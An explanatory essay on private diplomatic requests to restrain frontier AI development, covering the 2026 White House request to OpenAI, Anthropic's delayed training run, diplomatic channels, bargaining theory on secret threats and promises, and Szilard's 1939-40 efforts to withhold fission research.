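# Private diplomatic requests to limit frontier AI development

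## What a confidential request for restraint is

In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). The request became public through a memo that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had sent to his staff.

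A confidential request for restraint is a private request to hold back a capability, which both parties can later deny or decline to discuss. Restraint means that a party does not build, test, train or release something they could, or does so later or on a smaller scale. The practice is much older than AI. In 1939 physicists asked one another not to publish results on nuclear fission, and governments have since privately asked allies, rivals and suppliers to hold back weapons programmes and exports. The deniability can be short-lived. OpenAI declined to comment when Gold first reported the request, but confirmed it in a public post soon afterwards.

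A treaty can secure the same restraint, but it is a written agreement between states with a procedure for bringing it into force, and each party can then hold the other to its wording. Someone who refuses a confidential request has broken no agreement. A public appeal, such as an open letter, puts pressure on people because others can see who asked and who refused.

Threats are harder to tell apart from requests. *Using Diplomatic Notes* (2007), a chapter of a State Department handbook for American diplomats, defines an ultimatum as a final demand whose rejection ends negotiations and leads to force or other direct action. Someone making a confidential request names no such penalty, but a government that depends on the asker for arms or aid can infer one. A usable test is whether the recipient could refuse and still have something left to negotiate.

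A legal order binds a company even if it disagrees with the reasons. Before its request to OpenAI, the administration had placed an export control order on Anthropic, a rival developer, which then withdrew its Mythos and Fable models. Gold noted that the Commerce Department issued that order, while the White House made the request to OpenAI. OpenAI was free to refuse, but the order against Anthropic had recently shown what the government could do instead.

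### The channels

Governments usually make such requests through a démarche, a formal statement of one government's position or wishes to an official of another. Only the US State Department can instruct an American embassy to deliver one, even when another agency supplied the content. The cable with its instructions gives the objective, the arguments, likely counterarguments and rebuttals, pitfalls, the sensitivities of other US departments and agencies, talking points, and any paper to leave behind. Diplomats usually deliver the message to the relevant office of the foreign ministry, but in extreme cases they may go to the foreign minister or head of state, according to ADST's *Demarching Orders* (2013), a collection of diplomats' recollections.

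An envoy who delivers a démarche commits the asking government to the position, and the official who hears it can usually only pass it upward. To allow for denial, a US embassy may leave a "non-paper", a plain sheet with no letterhead or watermark that must not be directly attributable to the US government. The government can disown the sheet but has more trouble disowning the visit, because the embassy cables home the name and title of the person it spoke to, along with the response.

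A démarche can also concern a company. FindLaw's *Reporting on demarches* reproduces a definition that Congress adopted in 1994 for cases of nuclear proliferation. It covers any official written or oral communication that expresses concern about an activity of the recipient government "or of a person within the jurisdiction of that government", or that asks the government to counter the activity. "Person" in American law normally includes companies, so one government asking another to restrain a firm on its territory is an established form of request.

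A letter from one leader to another is a more serious step, because the president or prime minister who signs it commits the government in his or her own name. A signed reply commits the other government in the same way. The leaders can keep the correspondence out of the newspapers, but neither can plausibly deny to the other having written it.

*Back-Channel Negotiation* (Wanis-St. John, 2006) defines back channels as official negotiations that the parties conduct in secret, alongside the acknowledged talks or in place of them. They bypass the usual diplomats in favour of negotiators who tend to be closer to the leader, and who can therefore explore more options and commit more readily to a tentative agreement. Both sides can deny that the channel exists, sometimes even to their own colleagues. Henry Kissinger, as national security adviser, hid his dealings with China and Russia from the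 US secretary of state. Contact can also begin before the leader authorises it. South Africa's justice minister, Jacobus Coetsee, opened contact with the imprisoned Nelson Mandela in 1985 and only later told President P. W. Botha, who then authorised the talks. A request made before such authorisation commits only the person making it, and the recipient may not know that.

An intermediary is a third party that carries a request between two sides or makes its own. Journalists carried messages during the Cuban Missile Crisis and the efforts to free the American hostages in Iran in 1979 and 1980. Wanis-St. John calls this officially sanctioned but deniable diplomacy. Such a messenger commits no one until a leader confirms the message, and either government can claim that the messenger was acting alone. However, the recipient has no sure way to tell an authorised message from a private initiative.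 An intermediary that makes its own request, such as a scientist or a neutral government, can offer only its own standing.

Unofficial dialogue, or Track II, brings together experts and former officials who can report to their governments but cannot bind them. The United States Institute of Peace distinguishes it from "track 1.5" meetings, where serving officials join the experts but speak in a personal capacity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which hosts both kinds, cites a US–China dialogue on nuclear strategy that ran from 2004 to 2019 and included think-tank experts, retired officials, and active government and military officials. A participant in such a meeting can suggest a limit and later tell a ministry how the other side responded. No participant can accept the limit on a government's behalf, and the governments can truthfully deny having asked for anything. Unofficial participants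 can also reach people whom officials cannot easily meet. The Carnegie Corporation gives the example of Ahrar al-Sham, an armed group in Syria.

People often call Track II dialogues back channels, as USIP notes, but Wanis-St. John separates the terms because Track II participants do not negotiate political agreements between decision-makers. His distinction is more useful for requests, since only an official channel can end in a promise. A secret Track II effort can become a back channel if its participants gain a mandate. The talks that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began unofficially and ended as government negotiations.

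Diplomatic procedures do not fit a company very well. Only the executives and the board can commit the firm. Officials of its own government can meet or telephone the executives, but a foreign government has to approach the company directly, ask the company's home government to intervene, or send someone on its behalf.

### Three kinds of secrecy

Secrecy can cover the request, its terms or the compliance, and one can leak while the others hold.

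When a request is secret, outsiders do not know that it was made. This secrecy is often partial, and a request can be hidden from the public but known to a legislature. In the 1994 law on proliferation, for example, Congress called on the State Department to summarise significant démarches, sent and received, in its reports, according to Counsel Stack's *Reporting on demarches*.

When only the terms are secret, outsiders know about the request but not exactly what the asker wanted or offered in return. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) acknowledged the government's request but mentioned only partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". According to Altman's leaked memo, the government was approving access customer by customer. Someone who read only the public post would have thought the government was just being told who the partners were.

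When compliance is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the recipient held back, or cannot tell why. A recipient may comply and blame a technical problem, or promise to comply and carry on. How easily it can do either depends on the activity. Customers notice when they cannot get a model, but a delay to training, which happens inside data centres, leaves little trace. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had postponed a training run, *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter TechTrenches, objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the run begin. The objection has some merit, and it applies more strongly to a private promise, which the public would not know to check. An asker who wants more than the recipient's word needs verification, a way to check that the recipient is holding back as promised.

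### Where an AI developer could stop

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the software responds to an input. Training is the automated process of adjusting those weights.

The developer starts by buying or renting specialised chips and the data-centre space to run them. A request at this point limits development furthest in advance, because a company cannot train models on chips it never obtains. It also limits other work, since the company uses the same chips to serve existing customers and run safety experiments.

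The start of a training run comes next. In pretraining, the initial stage, the model learns from a huge dataset and develops its basic capabilities. This is the most expensive and time-consuming part of building a large language model, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic postponed this stage by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the delay as the company's own decision, made to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave in line with human values and intent), according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and UA.News reported that Amodei acknowledged this work would make up part of the lost time.

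Developers then train the pretrained model further, on examples of good answers and on tasks where success earns an automatic reward. This training turns a text predictor into an assistant or a coding agent, and can add substantial capability. Developers also use it to teach refusals. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5.6 to refuse prohibited requests for help with cyberattacks. Stopping all further training would also stop this refusal training, so anyone requesting a halt would probably have to specify which kind of training they meant.

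A developer can start using a model internally well before any customer sees it. Staff can have it write code and run experiments for its successor, so some proposals for restraint aim at this stage. Gupta reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build a more capable one. According to TechTrenches, Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself, exempting alignment, security and safety work.

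Release comes last, and a developer can do it gradually. GPT-5.6 went first to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). A developer can also withdraw a model, as Anthropic did, while it alone holds the weights. It cannot recall copies of weights it has published for download, so a request to limit that kind of release has to arrive before publication.

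A training cap is a limit on the computing power, duration or resulting capability of a training run. The choice of measure matters. The total computation in a run is roughly

number of chips × operations per second that each chip achieves × seconds of running time.

A developer can get around a cap on duration alone by adding chips, since in the ideal case twice as many chips finish the same run in half the time. A cap on total computation prevents this, although better algorithms can still get more capability out of the same amount of computation. A cap on capability would directly limit what the asker fears, but nobody can measure capability until training has produced at least a partial model to test. Anthropic's delay moved a starting date, and the announcement didn't limit the duration, computation or capability of the run that would follow.

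A release limit restricts who may use a finished model, or from when. The two measures act on different stages:

| Stage | Under a training cap | Under a release limit |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Continues | Continues |
| Starting a training run | Stops above the cap; smaller runs continue | Continues |
| Further training | Stops only if the cap counts it | Continues |
| Internal use | Continues for models already trained | Continues |
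| Release | Continues for models already trained or under the cap | Stops for excluded users, or until a set date |

A developer under a release limit can still keep its most capable model to itself and use it to build the next one. The limit fairly directly addresses the concern that criminals will get hold of the model through ordinary access, but it leaves most of the danger in place if the asker is worried about theft of the weights or a race towards more capable systems.

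### Five questions for each case

Asking the same questions about a physicist's letter and a call to a chief executive makes these very different cases comparable.

1. Who asked? The particular office or person matters, because a head of government and a junior official can use the same words with very different authority.
2. For what? For AI, the answer has to name the stage: a request to delay a release is not weak evidence of a request to stop training, it is evidence of something else.
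3. With what leverage? Leverage is whatever the asker can give or take away, such as aid, arms, licences, contracts, market access or force. It counts even if nobody mentioned it.
4. How long did the request stay private? The period runs from the request to the first public account, and it helps to know who disclosed it.
5. What did the recipient do? It may have complied, complied in part, stalled, refused, or promised one thing and done another. Where it did hold back, it may have had its own reasons for doing so.

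Researchers can study confidential requests only when somebody has leaked, declassified or chosen to describe them. Wanis-St. John faced the same problem with secret negotiations, which can be studied only if their existence, conduct and outcome are known. Any list of requests omits those that both sides still keep secret, and there is no good way to tell whether these succeeded more or less often than the known ones.

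## Why ask in private: the bargaining logic

Rivals sometimes hold back without being asked. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005), an essay by the economist Thomas Schelling first published in 1960, uses the example of the nuclear test moratorium that the United States and the Soviet Union were then observing. They had signed nothing and had no right to inspect each other, but Schelling thought both had probably kept to it anyway, except perhaps for tests that were easy to disguise. Each side was giving up improvements to its weapons while the other did the same, and each would probably resume testing if the other did. A signed arms treaty rests mainly on the same expectation. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the United States followed within weeks, as Schelling had thought likely, but the prospect of that response hadn't been enough to save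 the moratorium.

Schelling's argument requires the two sides to share an interest, but not to trust each other. Two enemies can both want to reduce the advantage of striking first, or to save money on weapons that cancel each other out. Schelling even thought they would see their common interest more clearly if they openly admitted their distrust. Thirty years later, researchers at Stanford's Center for International Security and Arms Control (1998) studied a similar approach called reciprocal unilateral measures. They worried that treaties might take too long to negotiate when both sides could cut their arsenals quickly.

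Political scientists call this tacit bargaining. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (2011) defines it as a state's attempt to influence another's choices through its own behaviour rather than through diplomatic exchanges. But behaviour is easy to misread. A government that sees activity stop at a rival's test site cannot tell restraint from a technical fault. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, a study of arms races that did not end in war, lists problems of interpretation among the sources of uncertainty, along with imperfect intelligence, deliberate misrepresentation and problems of control.

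A request in words lets the asker name the activity that should stop and offer something in return. The offer matters because, as Schelling also pointed out, narrower arms-control measures are more likely to favour one side, while the biases in a large package tend to cancel out. A request that one party stop one activity is about as narrow as a measure can be. The recipient bears most of the burden, so the asker usually has to add an inducement or a penalty.

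### What publicity does to a threat

The recipient of a threat has to decide whether to believe it. A government that does not intend to carry out a threat still has good reason to make one, so the threat alone is weak evidence of its intentions. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, argued that publicity helps make threats credible by creating audience costs, the harm a leader suffers at home or abroad for publicly backing down.

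Fearon modelled a crisis as a war of attrition. At each moment both leaders choose whether to attack, back down or escalate, and backing down does a leader more harm the longer the public confrontation lasts. A leader who was bluffing would want to get out early, so one who stays in gradually reveals a willingness to fight. In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Observable military strength has no direct effect once the crisis has begun, because both leaders could consider it before they entered. Fearon inferred that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states.

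All this assumes that an audience notices the threat and punishes the leader who abandons it. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* describes two ongoing disputes, over how far audiences do this and how researchers could find out. Leaders who expect punishment will avoid threats they might have to drop, so the historical record may contain few punished leaders even if the theory is right.

A public demand makes it harder for the asker to retreat. It also makes it harder for the recipient to give way, because the recipient has an audience too. For someone seeking restraint, this second effect is the larger problem.

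### How a less credible threat can succeed

Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) models crisis bargaining between two leaders who each answer to a domestic audience. Though a private threat is less credible than a public one, he finds it can be just as effective, because a leader who yields in private avoids the political consequences. This depends on the retreat staying hidden from the people who would punish it. He illustrates the argument with the dispute between the United States and Britain over the border between Alaska and Canada.

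A simple inequality makes the trade-off concrete. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and none of these authors uses it. The recipient complies if

b + p·s ≥ c + q·h

where

- b is the value of the inducement;
- p is the probability, in the recipient's eyes, that refusal will bring the penalty;
- s is the size of the penalty;
- c is the cost of restraint;
- q is the chance that the request becomes known;
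- h is the cost of being seen to yield.

The left side is what the recipient gains by complying, including the penalty it expects to avoid, and the right side is what it loses. Suppose b = 4, s = 20, c = 10 and h = 8, all in the same unit. Suppose also that going public raises the credibility of the penalty from 0.4 to 0.6, but raises the chance of exposure from 0.2 to 1.

| | Private request | Public request |
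|---|---|---|
| Gain from complying, b + p·s | 4 + 0.4 × 20 = 12 | 4 + 0.6 × 20 = 16 |
| Loss from complying, c + q·h | 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 11.6 | 10 + 1 × 8 = 18 |
| Recipient's choice | Complies | Refuses |

Publicity adds 4 to the gain and 6.4 to the loss. The public request would succeed only if the recipient thought the penalty was at least 70% likely.

Secrecy changes the recipient's answer only when its loss from restraint falls within a certain range. With the other numbers unchanged, the recipient accepts a public request if that loss is at most 8, and a private one if it is at most 10.4. Above 10.4 it refuses both, so asking in private doesn't help.

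The private request also fails if the recipient thinks a leak is too likely. If q is the chance of exposure, the recipient's gain of 12 equals its expected loss of 10 + 8q when q = 0.25, so it refuses if it estimates the chance at more than 25%. A government with a reputation for leaking can therefore lose the deal even if it would have kept this secret.

The inequality leaves out the chance that the recipient complies and suffers the penalty anyway. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, argued that even severe and highly credible threats can fail if the target doubts that compliance will spare it, using bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme as an example. If r is the chance of punishment despite compliance, the term p·s shrinks to (p − r)·s. In the private example, the recipient refuses if r is above 2%. Askers who put all their effort into sounding serious may be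 neglecting the easier task of assuring the recipient that it won't be punished if it complies.

### Secrets that both sides keep

Being found out can have quite different consequences from being publicly exposed. During the Korean War, the Soviet Union covertly deployed an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 personnel in air combat and anti-aircraft roles. American intelligence quickly detected them, but Washington chose to keep quiet. John Schuessler recounts the episode in H-Diplo's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), a discussion of a book by the political scientist Austin Carson.

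Carson's explanation is that both governments wanted to keep the war limited. Exposure would have strengthened the people on each side who were calling for retaliation. Concealment also showed each government that the other was trying to avoid a wider war. In the E-International Relations interview *Austin Carson*, he said that limited war is hard to achieve, and the earlier article *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) treats secrecy as a way to create lasting limits. An intervention can remain officially unacknowledged even after wide press coverage. Carson thinks such "open secrets" still have some value, because refusing to admit the obvious shows a continued commitment to keeping the war small.

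Carson studied military interventions, so his theory applies to requests only by analogy. If the analogy holds, q in the inequality should measure the chance that the request becomes known to someone who can punish the recipient for yielding. A foreign intelligence service that learns of the request and says nothing does not harm the recipient in this way.

The theory correctly explains both the outcome and the process in 12 of the 16 interventions in Carson's book. It assumes that leaders on both sides want to avoid large-scale escalation, which reviewers in the roundtable questioned. Schuessler suspected that secrecy works in wars that the great powers can accept losing, and doubted that it would restrain the United States and China in a war over Taiwan. Jessica Weeks objected that leaders care about their own survival in office, and that a leader who hides a firm response risks looking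 weak. Carson granted that real incentives are more complicated than those in his theory. But he guessed that leaders can seldom take their country into a very large war and stay in power, and added that they can pair a hidden action with a milder public one.

Schuessler's objection is the more serious one for requests. Secrecy helps only when the recipient's expected losses from restraint fall within a certain range, and a recipient that considers a capability essential to its survival expects losses far above that range.

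### What the asker gains

The inequality describes only the recipient's choice. Askers have their own reasons for privacy. Wanis-St. John groups these into four uncertainties that leaders face when they consider negotiating.

Entering talks can itself be a concession. From 1985, Israeli and PLO officials met in secret because meeting openly would have implied recognition. Israel outlawed such contacts at the time, and the PLO discouraged them. Leaders also worry about spoilers, people with an interest in wrecking an agreement, who can't mobilise against talks they don't know about. Leaders are also unsure what the other side would accept, since both sides start with exaggerated public demands. A leader with an open and a secret channel can try a different proposal in each and compare the reactions. Finally, leaders fear being associated with failure, and a failed secret approach damages their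 prestige less.

The same reasons apply to someone who wants restraint. A public refusal shows everyone that he is worried and failed to get his way, while after a private one he can try again with a better offer. But Wanis-St. John assumes that the negotiators are close to the leader and free to depart from declared policy. A junior official who asks in private has secrecy but lacks that freedom, and can learn little about what the other side would accept.

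### The case against asking in private

Katagiri and Min recount in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* that many scholars have regarded private statements as easy to make and easy to dismiss. Voters don't punish a government that bluffs in private and then does nothing. In the example above, the recipient complies only if it thinks the penalty is at least 38% likely. The example assumed 40%, so a slightly more sceptical recipient would refuse. Kurizaki's result therefore doesn't help an asker if the recipient barely believes its private threats.

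Either side can also easily break a private promise, because it can deny having made it. The recipient can take the inducement and continue development in secret, or the asker can withhold the inducement once the recipient has stopped. The injured party may hesitate to complain, because doing so would reveal its own part in the bargain. A new president or chief executive may not know about the promise.

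Secret talks also leave people out. The Israeli military had no part in the secret Oslo talks of 1993. The Palestinian negotiator Hassan Asfour told Wanis-St. John in an interview that its leaders therefore took a harder line in the next round, on withdrawal from Gaza and Jericho. The small secret teams also didn't always properly pass on their understandings to the large official delegations that had to work out the details. Uri Savir, one of the chief Israeli negotiators, said that relying on secrecy had caused "a detachment from public opinion". Opposition grew on both sides, and Wanis-St. John reported in a later article, *Peace Processes Secret Negotiations*, that the interim agreements proved difficult to implement.

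Other writers on negotiation also describe drawbacks of secrecy. Pruitt (2008) warned that heavy reliance on back channels can produce flimsy agreements that have too narrow a base of support or leave major issues unresolved. The Program on Negotiation's *The Pros and Cons of Back-Channel Negotiations* adds that secrecy holds off critics only for a time, and that they may fight an agreement harder if they think the process was unfair. According to a Tufts University event report on diplomacy between the United States, Russia and Ukraine, a mediator in a half-secret process cannot say publicly who is obstructing the talks, so the public blames the mediator for the lack of progress. The report adds that any party can leak something, true or false, to upset the negotiations.

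Private talks may leave out allies. In 1962, for example, the United States secretly promised the Soviet Union that it would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, a NATO ally.

The Israeli–Palestinian record is weaker evidence against secrecy than it first appears. Hamas and the Israeli settlers who campaigned against the agreements objected to the terms, and would have objected to the same terms after open talks. The open talks had also produced no agreement in the two years before Oslo. Stopping a single activity requires fewer people to cooperate than a military withdrawal does, but they still include the engineers, who will want to know why their project suddenly halted.

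### How private words acquire weight

Katagiri and Min tested the view that private statements are worth little. They statistically analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, comparing what Soviet leaders said and did with how the White House judged their resolve. Private statements affected those judgements more than public statements, which were noisier, but material actions affected them most. The study covers only one crisis and the White House's view of it, but sceptics would expect private statements to count for little in such a case.

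One explanation for why private threats can be credible is that they put a relationship at risk. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2024) pointed out that a threat over one issue can cause a breach on others, as the threatened state revises its view of the threatener's intentions. A government that cares little about the issue won't want to run that risk, so one that threatens anyway reveals something about how much it cares, even if no one else hears the threat. The argument works best between parties with a lot of other business to lose, because a stranger risks none by making a threat and so doesn't reveal how much it cares.

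Reputation can have a similar effect in repeated dealings. Anne Sartori argued in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) that states value a reputation for honest diplomacy because they need others to believe them next time. A private bluff damages that reputation only with those who know about it. This is enough to discourage bluffing if the same people expect to meet again, but less effective if one of them is about to leave office.

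An asker can also make a sacrifice that the public doesn't see, such as delivering part of the promised aid in advance or quietly delaying a licence. A formal model in *Costly Concealment* (2022) suggests that states can reassure each other simply by maintaining a cooperative outward story, because keeping up that story is a burden for a hostile state that is secretly planning something else. A recipient could then take some reassurance from an asker's steady good behaviour, but only after observing it for a while.

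A secret promise can be more credible because exposure would hurt the leader who made it. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, studied leaders who secretly reassured an enemy despite strong opposition at home. The enemy can hurt such a leader by revealing the assurance to his domestic opponents, and the assurance could also leak without either side intending it. A leader who accepts these risks probably means what he says. Yarhi-Milo's cases were Richard Nixon's secret assurances to the Chinese leadership in 1972 and the Israeli–Palestinian talks in Oslo.

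This partly answers the complaint that deniable promises are easy to break, but only if the leader has opponents who would care and the other side has enough proof for people to believe its disclosure. A note without a letterhead may not be enough. The asker's promise is also more believable if a leak would hurt the asker, while the recipient is more willing to comply if a leak is unlikely. The asker therefore has good reason not to write a signed letter that mentions its own offer but omits the recipient's concession, since such a letter would favor the recipient.

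To address the problem of excluded officials, Pruitt recommends spending enough time to build a broad central coalition behind the agreement. The asker would bring in the ministries, commanders or allies who could later obstruct it. This makes the deal more likely to hold, but telling more people also makes a leak more likely.

### When each recipient waits for the others

An asker often needs restraint from several parties at once, such as competing AI developers, and each may be willing to hold back only if the rest do. A holdout is a recipient whose refusal leaves the others worse off for holding back, or makes their restraint pointless, and it can undo the whole arrangement. The arithmetic below is again only an illustration.

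Suppose that there are five recipients, that each is 90% likely to comply, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that all five comply is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

or 59%. An asker who had five encouraging conversations might easily expect better. Any one recipient, looking at the other four, sees about a 66% chance that they will all hold back. If it wants to be 80% sure before giving anything up, it will refuse, and the others will then have even less reason to comply. The original 90% was therefore too optimistic. To satisfy this recipient, each of the other four would have to be about 95% reliable.

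Independence is a strong assumption. If one pressure acts on all five, so that they all comply or all refuse, the chance that all five comply could be as high as 90%. If no two ever refuse together, it falls to 50%. An asker with real power over every recipient is therefore in a much better position than one who has to persuade each separately.

Now suppose that each recipient can see the others complying. Since each prefers to hold back as long as the rest do, none has a reason to leave. This requires visibility in both directions. If company A can see that company B has stopped, but B can't see what A is doing, B may be about to start again. A knows this and may decide to start first. The arrangement is much steadier when each recipient knows that the others are complying and that the others know it is complying too. Game theorists call this common knowledge when everyone also knows that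 everyone knows, and so on without end. A joint public announcement comes close to creating it in one step, because everyone hears the promise and knows that everyone else has heard it. The recipients still need some way to check whether the others are keeping the promise.

Separate private requests create none of this knowledge. Each recipient knows only about its own conversation, though it may suspect the others. The asker can assure each one that the other four have agreed, but would be tempted to say so whether or not it was true. A recipient can't check with the others without revealing the request. Even a recipient that intends to comply can't reassure the others by complying, because they don't know about it. Deniability makes it easier for each recipient to yield, but it also means the others can't rely on its having done so.

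A third party may be able to help. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, argued that when more than two states are involved, they have more ways to communicate their intentions without giving anything up, including statements by a third party to a dispute. An intermediary that all five recipients trust could tell each of them what the others had promised. However, Trager's argument concerns states in a dispute, and the intermediary would still have to find out whether the recipients were keeping their promises.

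Alternatively, the asker can keep the request secret from the public but let the recipients know about one another, for instance by bringing them all into one room. This restores mutual knowledge, but it also means more parties know the secret. If each party has an independent 5% chance of leaking it, a request between one asker and one recipient has just under a 10% chance of becoming public. With one asker and five recipients, the chance is about 26%, slightly above the level at which the recipient in the earlier example refuses.

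## Requests to scientists and suppliers, 1939 to 2024

In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, tried to get laboratories in several countries to keep the same secret. He had no job, no official position and no way to punish anyone who refused.

The secret concerned fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus when a neutron hits it, which physicists had discovered only weeks earlier. If each fission released new neutrons, these could split more nuclei and start a chain reaction. If every fission caused two more, about 80 doublings would split roughly a kilogram of uranium. But many neutrons escape or get absorbed, so whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons each fission released, which was the number Szilard wanted to keep out of print.

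Weart reconstructed the story from private papers and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. They also suspected he wanted to make money, because he had patented the idea.

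### The first request, February to April 1939

Szilard started with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was one of the few that could detect the neutrons. In the letter, which survives, Szilard warned of bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". He didn't quite ask for anything, but he explained that physicists in New York were discussing whether to withhold results and that he would send a cable if they decided to. In the reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he remembered telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned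 out to release neutrons, but the letter he sent was much weaker.

Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, so the French team assumed that the New York physicists had dropped the idea. In mid-March the French team announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to withhold the papers, and he reluctantly arranged a delay. When the French note reached New York, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He also thought Joliot would have to agree to withhold his results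 if the Americans stayed silent, because they could read his work while he couldn't read theirs. This was Szilard's only leverage, and it was weak because the physicist who publishes also gets the credit.

The definite request went out by telegram on 31 March. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist in Szilard's circle, signed it because he was a close friend of Joliot's collaborator Hans Halban. Under the proposal, authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing until publication was safe. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

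Most of the people whom Szilard's group approached agreed:

- Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, two prominent British physicists, promised support, and the group expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate.
- A team at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers.
- Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that physicists could keep it secret, but drafted a letter asking his Copenhagen institute to wait before publishing.

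Joliot cabled in early April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had reported on the Carnegie team's neutrons in February. Szilard answered that those were delayed neutrons, a harmless side effect, and asked again. Joliot replied that he thought it best to publish now. On 7 April his team sent *Nature* a second note, reporting three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, and the Columbia group had estimated two.

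### Why Paris refused

Joliot explained his refusal in a letter of 19 April. He accepted the principle of an agreement but thought it had to cover every laboratory likely to work on the question. He said the articles already in print were his only reasons for refusing.

Joliot's colleagues later recalled other reasons for refusing. They feared that a competitor would publish first, which could cost them the money they needed to develop nuclear power. Joliot also disliked secrecy in principle. The team doubted that manuscripts passed around four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. They also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, especially since, as far as they knew, it came from two refugees with loose ties to Columbia. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. That seems right, since the only letter Fermi had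 sent gave them good reason to expect competition.

The American side also gave up for lack of information. George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist who had to decide whether to keep withholding the papers, didn't know how many others had already agreed, so he judged the attempt hopeless. Szilard's campaign delayed a paper of his own, written with his colleague Walter Zinn, by two weeks. According to a notice kept with the letters of Mitchell (1940), publications manager of the American Institute of Physics, the *Physical Review* moved the paper from its issue of 1 April 1939 to that of 15 April.

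The second French note appeared on 22 April and convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Official research programmes followed in both countries.

### The second attempt, 1940

Szilard wrote to Joliot in July 1939 that they might still halt the more dangerous publications later, as a "second line of defense". After war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while those in the neutral United States continued.

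This time Szilard started with his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper in which he concluded that a reactor made of uranium and carbon would probably work, and asked the editor, John Tate, not to print it yet. He also proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, since they had not yet established their reputations. Nothing came of the proposal because the government's uranium committee, under Lyman Briggs, did very little.

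On 23 May Szilard told Tate that Briggs had asked for the delay. In a covering letter to Briggs, he wrote that he was following a course they had agreed on 27 April. But according to Weart, all Szilard got from the committee's meeting that day was an admiral's suggestion that the physicists might censor themselves. The two accounts are consistent if Briggs let Szilard use his name to request a delay that Szilard already wanted. In 1946 Szilard wrote that the journal had delayed the paper "at my request". He also hinted at official backing when he asked Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper. In 1939 he had made such requests mainly in his own name or his friends', and had learned that those names carried little weight.

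Turner agreed, which mattered because he had predicted that neutrons would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. That element was plutonium, the material of the Nagasaki bomb, and Turner hadn't realised that he was describing the easiest route to a weapon.

Fermi meanwhile had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but this time Pegram sided with secrecy. German scientists later got the wrong result in their own experiments, abandoned carbon and tried to use heavy hydrogen, which they never had enough of. This is the best evidence that the secrecy achieved something, though Weart claims only that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

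One important paper still appeared, in the *Physical Review* on 15 June 1940. In it, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson reported from Berkeley on neptunium, the first step towards Turner's new element. They had not connected their work with fission and weren't defying anyone.

Their paper brought protests from as far away as Britain and helped Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist who chaired a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences. Breit had begun writing to journal editors, asking them to send him papers on fission before publication. His committee would review the papers by mail, release the harmless ones, and circulate the others only to a limited number of researchers. The journals would eventually print the withheld papers with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. The editors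 agreed, and within a few weeks Breit controlled all American publication on fission without any government involvement.

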